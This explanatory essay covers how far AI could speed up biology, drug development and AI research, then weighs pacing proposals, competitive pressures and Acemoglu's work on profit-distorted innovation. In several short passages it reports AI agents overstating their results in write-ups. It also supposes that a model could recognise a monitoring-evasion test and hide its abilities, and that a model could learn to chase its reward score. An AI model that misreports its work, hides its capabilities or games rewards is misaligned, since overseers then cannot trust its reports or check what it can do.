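Experiments limit progress in biology much more than in mathematics, but the best-known forecast for biology is very optimistic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. That period would begin when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A single copy could count as moderately superhuman, but much of the predicted effect comes from the number of copies and their speed.

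Amodei observes that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. And because many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on them at the same time.

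The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it seems because it was chosen with hindsight. Bacteria have many other odd features that never led to a useful tool, and an AI working in 1990 would have had to investigate many of those too. The fact that some scientists make several major discoveries is better evidence, although one big success also brings a scientist more money and better students for the next attempt.

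*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, extends the forecast to technology in general and predicts a century of progress in less than a decade. It bases this on growth in the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's total capacity for such work grows about 25-fold, because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and each unit of computing power does about ten times as much as the year before. If AI and human researchers each contribute 1 unit of effort in some year, then a year later people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total is 13 times as large.

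However, progress increases less than proportionally with the amount of thinking AI does. In Benjamin Jones's formula, a 25-fold increase in AI's capacity counts as higher machine productivity, so it soon runs into the ceilings in the table. If AI can take over only half of the tasks that people do in a field, extra thinking can make progress at most nine times as fast, while Forethought's forecast requires a speed-up of more than tenfold. The forecast partly accounts for differences between fields, with faster gains in mathematics and computational biology than in particle physics and drug development.

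Experiments take time, which is Amodei's stated reason for not predicting a century of progress in a single year. Cells grow at their own speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. But he expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments through laboratory robots or telling people which ones to run. Relying on people would remove fewer delays, because if an AI designs a thousand experiments and graduate students carry them out, the students' time still limits the pace. How far biology speeds up therefore depends a lot on progress in robotics.

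### Why drugs take so long

Slow human trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development. A team has to find a protein involved in the disease, find a compound that acts on it, and then test that compound in cells, animals and people. Suppose this takes 12 years, 5 in the laboratory and 7 in human trials and review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug still takes 7.5 years. Getting it to patients in 5 years would also require shorter trials.

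Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also approve very effective drugs faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If AI finds much better drugs, he expects the whole process to take about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once.

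This argument applies well to drugs with large, quick effects. It is weaker for drugs meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing, because a trial has to run long enough for untreated people to get worse. Finding rare side effects also takes many patients, however well the drug works. The COVID vaccines had unusual advantages. COVID was so common that trials quickly collected enough infections to compare the groups, and governments paid for doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

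AI could still increase the number of new drugs without making trials faster. If one candidate in ten succeeds in trials and better design raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. The success rate in trials is a better measure of AI-designed drugs than the number of candidates, because a company can fill its pipeline with promising molecules years before anyone knows whether they help patients.

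Law and politics add further delays. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are bigger obstacles than Amodei does. Governments can change approval rules, unlike the growth rate of cells. AI could help by writing applications and analysing safety data, but that does little good if the regulator takes as long as before to decide. Trials also need funding, which is a problem for diseases that mostly affect poor people.

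### AI research itself

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine in how much AI could speed it up. Most of it happens on computers, and researchers can score some results automatically, but testing a new way of training models takes a lot of expensive computing. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental work. They expected that a shortage of computing power for experiments would still hold back progress.

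OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI already does. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents finish such tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

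Someone has to check which of an AI agent's attempts succeeded, so a 46% success rate does not mean that AI has taken over 46% of the work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the person spends 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours on average, a saving of only 6%. At 46%, the average falls to 2.12 hours and the saving rises to 29%. Under these assumptions, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. Faster checking also helps, which is one reason why AI has come further in mathematics.

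Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If the bottleneck model is right, the tasks with the lowest success rates matter most for the overall pace. Similarly, OpenAI said in September that it expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

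Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which the models had never seen. The human method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

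This is a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked. Most researchers given the same assignment would probably also have failed to match it. But the exaggerated write-ups are a problem at any level of ability. If people can't trust an agent's report of its own results, a person has to repeat the analysis, which takes up most of the time the agent saved.

In July, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, computing power and a budget of $3,000 for using AI models. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' versions. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents could read the literature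 and run hundreds of experiments, but they were bad at deciding which ideas deserved more time and at noticing when an approach had failed.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents' own reviews found many of the flaws that the experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Neither agent spent even half of its budget. The team acknowledges that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The study also used older models than those of December. Even so, the failures look much like the poor judgment that Epoch AI found in office work.

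The results for a whole company are more impressive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI use, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

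The estimate is very uncertain. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, which is where AI research was likely to speed up first. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

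In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for themselves, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, but bottlenecks would produce a large gap between personal and company-wide speed. By Benjamin Jones's formula, a 12-fold increase in productivity on tasks that take 40% of the budget would only about double the rate of progress.

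Commentators disagree about what a doubling leads to. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

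How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on whether it starts to supply the ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the core ideas they named. But one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

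## What would be lost by stopping at controllable systems

If AI keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can reliably redirect or switch off. A society that refused to build them would give up any benefits that only such systems can provide. Anthony Aguirre, who argues for Tool AI, expects that loss to be surprisingly small. The opposing argument is that people would die while waiting for slower progress.

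### The argument that tools are enough

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions on its own, or AlphaGo, which was brilliant but only at Go. Systems with two are more useful but need careful management. He would rule out only systems that match or exceed the best people in all three. He proposes that governments enforce this by capping the computing power used to train and run models, and by imposing strict liability (responsibility for harm even without negligence) on developers who combine the three properties.

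Aguirre expects the benefits to come from people who already do research. The world has plenty of nuclear physicists and biologists, so he would give them powerful tools instead of building machines to replace them. He admits that cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. But if a great benefit turns out to need superintelligence, people can still build it once they know how to do it safely, while they may never recover from a disaster caused by rushing.

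How much would be lost depends a lot on what counts as a tool. Aguirre wants people to be closely involved in what a system does and to keep the important decisions. AI may not take over those decisions, so each one can become a weak link. The agents that built a prototype operating system in eight days this November could hardly have done so if a person had to approve every step. Aguirre is also only confident about people's ability to manage such tools when they are about as capable as the best systems of March 2025, and current models are well past that.

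### Better machines or more automated tasks

Superintelligence could speed up research by doing the machines' current tasks better or by taking over more of the tasks that people do. Benjamin Jones's research model can separate these effects. As before, machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of spending, and the elasticity is 0.5 (−1 on his bottleneck scale). If AI takes over no new tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of

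1 / (0.667 + 0.333/√λ)²

where λ is how many times as productive machines become. If AI takes over 80% of the tasks that people do now, the factor is

1 / (0.133 + 0.6/√λ)²

The first term in the brackets represents the remaining human work and sets the ceiling.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
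|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If AI takes over no new tasks, stopping at a tenfold improvement gives up little, because progress already runs at three-quarters of its maximum speed. A hundredfold improvement brings it to nine-tenths. If AI automates 80% of the human tasks, progress reaches only about a sixth of its maximum speed with a tenfold improvement and about half with a hundredfold improvement. So the case for stopping is strong in fields where AI can take over few tasks, such as particle physics, and weaker in fields where it can take over most, such as software design.

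The second case looks less bad when the loss is measured in years of waiting. If no new tasks are automated, progress that would have taken a century at the old speed takes 60 years with the tenfold machines and 44 with unlimited ones. With 80% automated, it takes about 10 years with the tenfold machines and 2 with unlimited ones. Stopping at the tenfold machines therefore adds about 15 years to the wait in the first case but fewer than 9 in the second. Someone waiting for a cure would gain far more from AI that takes over most research tasks, which cuts the wait from 60 years to 10, than from unlimited machines that take over no new ones.

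These figures are multiples of what machines do now per dollar, not of human ability, so they don't show where superintelligence begins. Even an extremely clever AI could fall short of the hundredfold column if centrifuges and telescopes stayed the same. Superintelligence might also automate the last human tasks, or make a slow experiment unnecessary, which this model cannot represent. The gaps in speed would narrow as ideas got harder to find.

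### The price of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, because of these deaths, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, new treatments would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

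(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The comparison is with a world that never gets these treatments. If Aguirre is right, controllable AI could also develop them, but later. Suppose it takes ten years longer and carries no risk of catastrophe. If people die at a constant rate and would otherwise live 40 more years on average, 78% of them survive the wait, and life expectancy is about 1,100 years. Superintelligence is then worth the gamble only if its risk of catastrophe is below 21%.

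Even that limit is too high, because it is based on a death rate of 2.5% a year, while 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. A more realistic rate brings the limit below 10%. The calculation therefore depends much more on what controllable AI could achieve than on whether people could live for 1,400 years or 14,000.

In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research reduces the risk over time. The best choice is usually to launch at once if the risk is low and to wait less than ten years if it is higher. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, and expecting a much better life after launch generally shortens it. In many cases Bostrom would develop the capability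 quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That plan assumes that developers can safely hold back a finished system, which is one of the points in dispute.

Bostrom's calculations also count only people who are alive now. Anyone who values future generations would accept much less risk. Bostrom stressed, when introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, that it leaves out other important factors, including how to minimise the risk of extinction for its own sake. One reader objected in the comments that the analysis assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, but that people will still quote it in favour of speed. Bostrom replied that he sees the paper's viewpoint as only one part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present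 circumstances.

Delay could also prolong poverty. At 3% growth a year, a poor family's income doubles in 23 years, and at 10% it doubles in about seven. But this assumes that the family's income grows as fast as the economy. Similarly, many of the people who die each day have diseases that doctors can already prevent or cure cheaply, but they lack money or a working clinic. A new discovery would not help them unless someone also paid to deliver it.

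Someone can accept that delaying AI would mean losing large benefits and still favor slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, yet he wants developers to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

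That could be justified even if we count only deaths. A one-year delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, and only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world. Even then, a two-year delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but Amodei's claim requires a much smaller improvement than the phrase "greatly reduce" suggests.

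### Limits that developers have proposed

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, is that even an AI that perfectly shared human values could slip out of control if it were too far beyond what people understand.

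In effect, Altman and Brockman propose staying with controllable AI until people can control something stronger. The first limit would depend on whether people can still supervise what models do. But they don't say where to set it, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability p to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over the words that follow, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to guessing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

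Four days later, Anthropic's chief scientist replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it is measured after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code.

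Models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

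Developers could also game a limit on loss, or rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. Aguirre favours caps on computing power, but a cap above 10²⁶ training calculations would not have affected most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. They used fewer than that, and many used far fewer.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors based at each company, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. The choice of check affects how much good a limit would prevent. A cap on general ability blocks useful systems along with dangerous ones, while a test for evading supervision could allow an AI that does 80% of a laboratory's work, as long as people can still see what it is doing. But a model that can recognise the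 test might hide what it can do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. Diario TI reports that he wants the law to let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

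### Why a single developer finds it costly to stop

Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and earns 4, while its rival earns 16. Each slowdown also reduces the expected damage to the world by 30, but only 1 of that would have fallen on the developer. A developer that slows down alone therefore loses 6 in earnings and avoids only 1 in damage. If both slow down, each still earns 10 and avoids 2 in damage, so both are better off than if neither had. But each could then earn 6 more by speeding up alone. Because the safety of other people is an externality, a developer that slows down alone to protect them loses business to its competitors.

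When OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, it described a real competitive disadvantage and pointed out that a developer that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

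Shorter pauses may do little harm. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove investors liked the decision. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, and that outsiders cannot confirm the original or the new training date.

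Rivals can't confirm it either, so the pause gives them little reason to slow down too. To address this, Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators permanent access to each company, much like employees have. Anthropic also hopes to lead by example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place.

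Governments also worry about falling behind one another. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. That fear may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and copy proven methods. If American companies held each new model back for longer, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

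A single American company has no such cushion, because its closest competitors are other American companies. A law that slowed all of them at once would harm each one much less than stopping alone would.

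## Why the most profitable uses are not always the most valuable

Even in a slower race, developers would choose what to build by how much they could earn from it. The crop-disease tool was worth 100 to society but only 10 to its developer. If developers earned a tenth of the value of every technology, they would do too little research but would still put the best projects first. They put projects in the wrong order because they can keep a much larger share of the value of some technologies than of others.

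### How profit moves researchers

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models this problem. A fixed number of researchers choose between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric cars. Researchers own what they invent and profit from selling it, so they move to the more profitable technology until both pay equally well. Some end up working on each, because a technology's products get cheaper as it advances and each further improvement earns less.

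More customers mean more profit, so a larger market attracts research. In one study that Acemoglu reviews, a 1% larger market for a type of drug came with 4% more new drugs of that type. But when two technologies are poor substitutes, scarcity can draw research toward what is scarce instead. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest, seed developers turned to the crops that had suffered most.

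Acemoglu doesn't count it as a distortion when large markets attract more research, since many customers usually means that many people benefit. But his model has only one household, so it leaves out differences in wealth. In reality, the size of a market also depends on how much its customers can spend. Acemoglu cites evidence that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. He also cites an estimate that world farm output could be 58% higher if agricultural research focused more on conditions in poorer countries.

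High markups also attract research, and in the model this does distort which research gets done. After regulators approved the melanoma drug Yervoy in 2011, Bristol-Myers Squibb charged $120,000 for four doses, which extended life by about four months. A price that high draws researchers towards similar drugs, even if those drugs improve health very little for each dollar spent.

Inventors also have no financial incentive to account for externalities, the harms and benefits their inventions bring to third parties. A better petrol engine earns its inventor the same profit whether or not its exhaust damages the climate.

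Finally, past work gives a field an advantage. A carmaker with decades of experience in petrol engines can improve them more easily than it can improve batteries. This path dependence magnifies the other effects, because researchers who join a field make later advances in it easier, which attracts more researchers. If path dependence is strong enough, all research eventually goes into one technology.

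Acemoglu's formula puts these effects together. Let R be the best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio that the market produces. In simplified notation:

R = (m₁/m₂ × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁))^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here m is the markup as a share of the price, and τ is a technology's harm to outsiders as a share of what it adds to output. The elasticity of substitution σ is now between the two technologies, and δ is the strength of path dependence. If R is 1, the market has the right balance of the two technologies. If R is 0.5, the market has twice as much of technology 2, relative to technology 1, as it should. Market size drops out because it changes the best ratio and the actual ratio by the same factor.

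In health care, technology 1 is prevention and technology 2 is cure. Acemoglu estimates that firms charge 46% above cost for prevention and 170% above cost for cures. Profit is therefore 32 cents of each dollar spent on prevention and 63 cents of each dollar on cures, so m₁/m₂ is about 0.5. The exponent is about 1.2, which lowers R to 0.43.

### Automation, health care and energy

To estimate σ and δ, Acemoglu looked at how research responded to outside changes. He used automation patents in countries whose workforces were ageing at different speeds, medical articles on 279 diseases, and the patents that 3,412 firms working on cars filed as fuel prices changed. He took the markups and harms from other sources. The patent rows below apply his values of R to the patent counts he used.

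| | Automation (against other technology) | Cures (against prevention) | Fossil-fuel cars (against clean ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity σ | 1.7–1.9 | 1.1 | 2.5–2.7 |
| R | 0.79–0.82 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Actual share of patents | 13% | 94% | 69% |
| Best share of patents | 11% | about 88% | 49–56% |
| Welfare gain from correction | about 1% | 5–6% of health care consumption | 2–3% |

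The shift in patents is smaller than you might expect from the R values. Automation's share would fall by about two percentage points, and prevention's would rise from 6% to 12%.

In the automation case, the harm comes from lost wages. People who lose a job typically earn about 15% less afterwards, which suggests that the old job paid more than their time was worth elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and could earn $85 in another job. A machine that costs $92 a day saves the firm $8, but it uses $92 of resources to free labour worth $85, so the economy loses $7. Acemoglu combined the 15% with an estimate of how many jobs industrial robots had removed, and put the harm from automation at 7%. Applying the exponent gives a best technology ratio 18% lower than the one the market produces.

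These inputs are very rough. If only half of workers earn such a premium, the gain from correcting automation falls from about 1% to 0.2%. The energy column includes only damage to the United States, at $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With worldwide damage included, at $185 per tonne, the best amount of fossil-fuel research is close to zero.

The health care estimate has a different weakness. Acemoglu sorted companies by industry code, so outpatient clinics and dentists count as prevention while drug companies count as cures. A clinic may have lower markups than a drug company for reasons unrelated to prevention. As a check, he compared 71 treatments and found that prevention produced about 60% more healthy years of life per dollar. Both methods favour prevention, but using this difference instead of markups gives an R of nearly 0.6 and a welfare gain of 17–18%, three times the gain estimated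 from markups.

Other ways of running the regressions give values of R from 0.34 to 0.83 for automation and from 0.11 to 0.45 for health care. The formula guarantees a value below 1 whenever automation has a harm and the alternative has none, so the data determine only how far below 1 it is. Acemoglu recommends "ample caution" and presents the results as a reason for better measurement.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to prove

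Cancer research provides more direct evidence that profit affects which projects firms choose. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes a few years with very sick patients but much longer with patients who would probably survive for a decade anyway. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether this difference drives companies away from research on early-stage cancer and prevention.

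Results from two prostate cancer trials were published in 2011. A private company paid for the trial for advanced cancer, which took 3 years. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the trial for early cancer, which took 18 years.

A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin. Ignoring the extensions that some drugs receive, a 3-year trial therefore leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2. If both drugs stay useful until 40 years after their invention, the patent covers 46% of the first drug's useful life after testing but only 9% of the second's. Society also loses from the delay, but the company loses a much larger share of its return. The gap would be wider if managers were also impatient.

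Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to other organs (five-year survival of about 10%) and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread (about 70%). More than 17,000 trials were for recurrent cancers, and only about 500 were for prevention. The pattern hardly changed when they adjusted for the years of life patients lose at each stage.

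Leukaemias and lymphomas help to rule out innocent explanations for this pattern, such as early cancers offering fewer scientific opportunities. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that regulators often let companies test drugs for these blood cancers by counting white blood cells, without waiting to see who survives. Such measures, called surrogate endpoints, allow short trials even for patients with good prospects. Among these cancers, Budish and colleagues found no tendency for research to fall as survival rose.

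According to the Institute for Progress, regulators relied on surrogate endpoints for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and private research was 112% higher for blood cancers. Cutting the delay by one year raised research by an estimated 7 to 23%.

Blood cancers may still be easier to study for other reasons. Comparing private and public research avoids this problem, because companies and governments face the same biology. Long delays reduced both, but they reduced private research significantly more. Regulators had also approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

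*What inventions are we missing?*, the slides for a later talk (Williams, 2019), estimates that each American cancer patient lost an average of 1.07 years of life because of the delays. For everyone diagnosed in 2003, that adds up to 890,000 years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year. This figure is too high as a measure of the loss caused by the profit motive alone, because it covers all losses from long delays, including those on projects that a government would also have put off.

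Budish and colleagues suggest more use of surrogate endpoints, subsidies for slow projects, or patents that start when a drug goes on sale. The patent reform would help only if patents, rather than impatient managers, are the main cause, and their results cannot show which is. Surrogate endpoints would help in either case if they predict survival. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* warns that one common choice, the time until a tumour grows again, often does not predict it.

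AI that designs molecules faster would not change these incentives. A company with ten times as many drug candidates could still earn the most by testing them on patients with months to live. An AI that found a reliable early predictor of survival could do more for prevention, but the company that paid for the discovery would share the benefit with every competitor.

### AI uses that are hard to charge for

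Some valuable projects attract no private money even when they are quick, because the firm paying for them would keep too little of their value. Drug companies capture only about 2 to 20% of the value of their drugs, according to studies that Budish and colleagues cite. The share is zero for some research, such as a large trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would pay for that trial, since everyone could use the answer for free.

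One AI product can be more profitable than another that benefits people more. Suppose a system that processes insurance claims saves an insurer $1 million a year. The insurer can see the saving in its accounts and might pay $400,000 a year for the system. A system that detects epidemics early might save a city $10 million a year, but the savings are spread over thousands of households and employers. If the city's health department can afford only $200,000 a year and each system costs $300,000 a year to run, the developer will build the insurer's system unless someone promises enough money for the city's.

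Proof that a product works can also be hard to charge for. A developer could spend three years testing whether its AI tutor improves children's reading. If it does, schools will know that such tutors work, and many will buy a cheaper one from a rival with a similar model. AI for processing insurance claims needs no such trial, because the insurer can see within weeks whether it works.

General-purpose models make this problem less severe than it is for drugs, because a developer that improves its model to sell to banks and law firms also improves it for nurses and teachers. The market is more likely to neglect the work specific to each use, such as collecting the data, running the trial and fitting the tool into a clinic. That work may cost little compared with training a model, so a government or charity could afford to fund it.

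### AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the argument to jobs. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their main example is three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States.

One tool gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane, so airlines would have no reason to pay for trained mechanics. Another suggests tests and repairs and leaves the decisions to the mechanic. This makes mechanics more capable, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced staff. A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with very few experts to displace.

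Only technologies like the last one, which create new kinds of expert work, count as clearly pro-worker. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may prefer to replace workers even when a tool that helps them would produce more. Workers with rare knowledge can demand higher pay, so managers gain by making them easier to replace. The firm's profit may rise even if total output falls, as with the $92 machine. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive. Developers then build what these customers want, and the developers already have the products and sales staff for automation. Many AI researchers also see matching or surpassing people as the field's highest goal.

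The evidence that this is happening with AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely partly on anecdotes. They are more careful in the abstract of the working-paper version, where they write only that market failures "may" lead to too little pro-worker AI.

Competition does sometimes produce helpful tools. One at Schneider Electric reportedly halves the time engineers need for maintenance reports, though nobody has data on its effect on wages. A Chinese delivery company added a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. The chatbot closed the gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers, and they went on to outperform the others. The company built it without any special policy.

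The argument also depends partly on how reliable AI is. Acemoglu and colleagues expect collaboration to work better than automation in many jobs because AI can be a useful adviser despite frequent mistakes, but must be nearly flawless to replace a worker. This fits the poor judgment current models show in office work. As models improve, this technical reason for keeping people involved will weaken, and whether they stay involved will depend more on the incentives.

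### Whether governments should steer

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies to encourage pro-worker AI. They would start with health care and education, which make up about 18% and 6% of American GDP and employ many people whose decisions AI could support. Grants would pay for useful tools, and more AI experts in government would help officials judge them. Tax reform would reduce the tax advantage of spending on machines rather than wages. Other proposals include stronger competition policy, more say for workers, protection against firms taking workers' expertise, and looser licensing rules.

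The usual objection to steering AI is that governments cannot tell in advance which technologies will replace workers. The Economic Innovation Group's essay *AI* notes that the inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it in 1964. Officials would have to predict whether workers will use a tool or lose their jobs to it, how much it will raise productivity, where new jobs will appear, and which later inventions will build on it. The essay adds that large AI companies know more than their regulators and could shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

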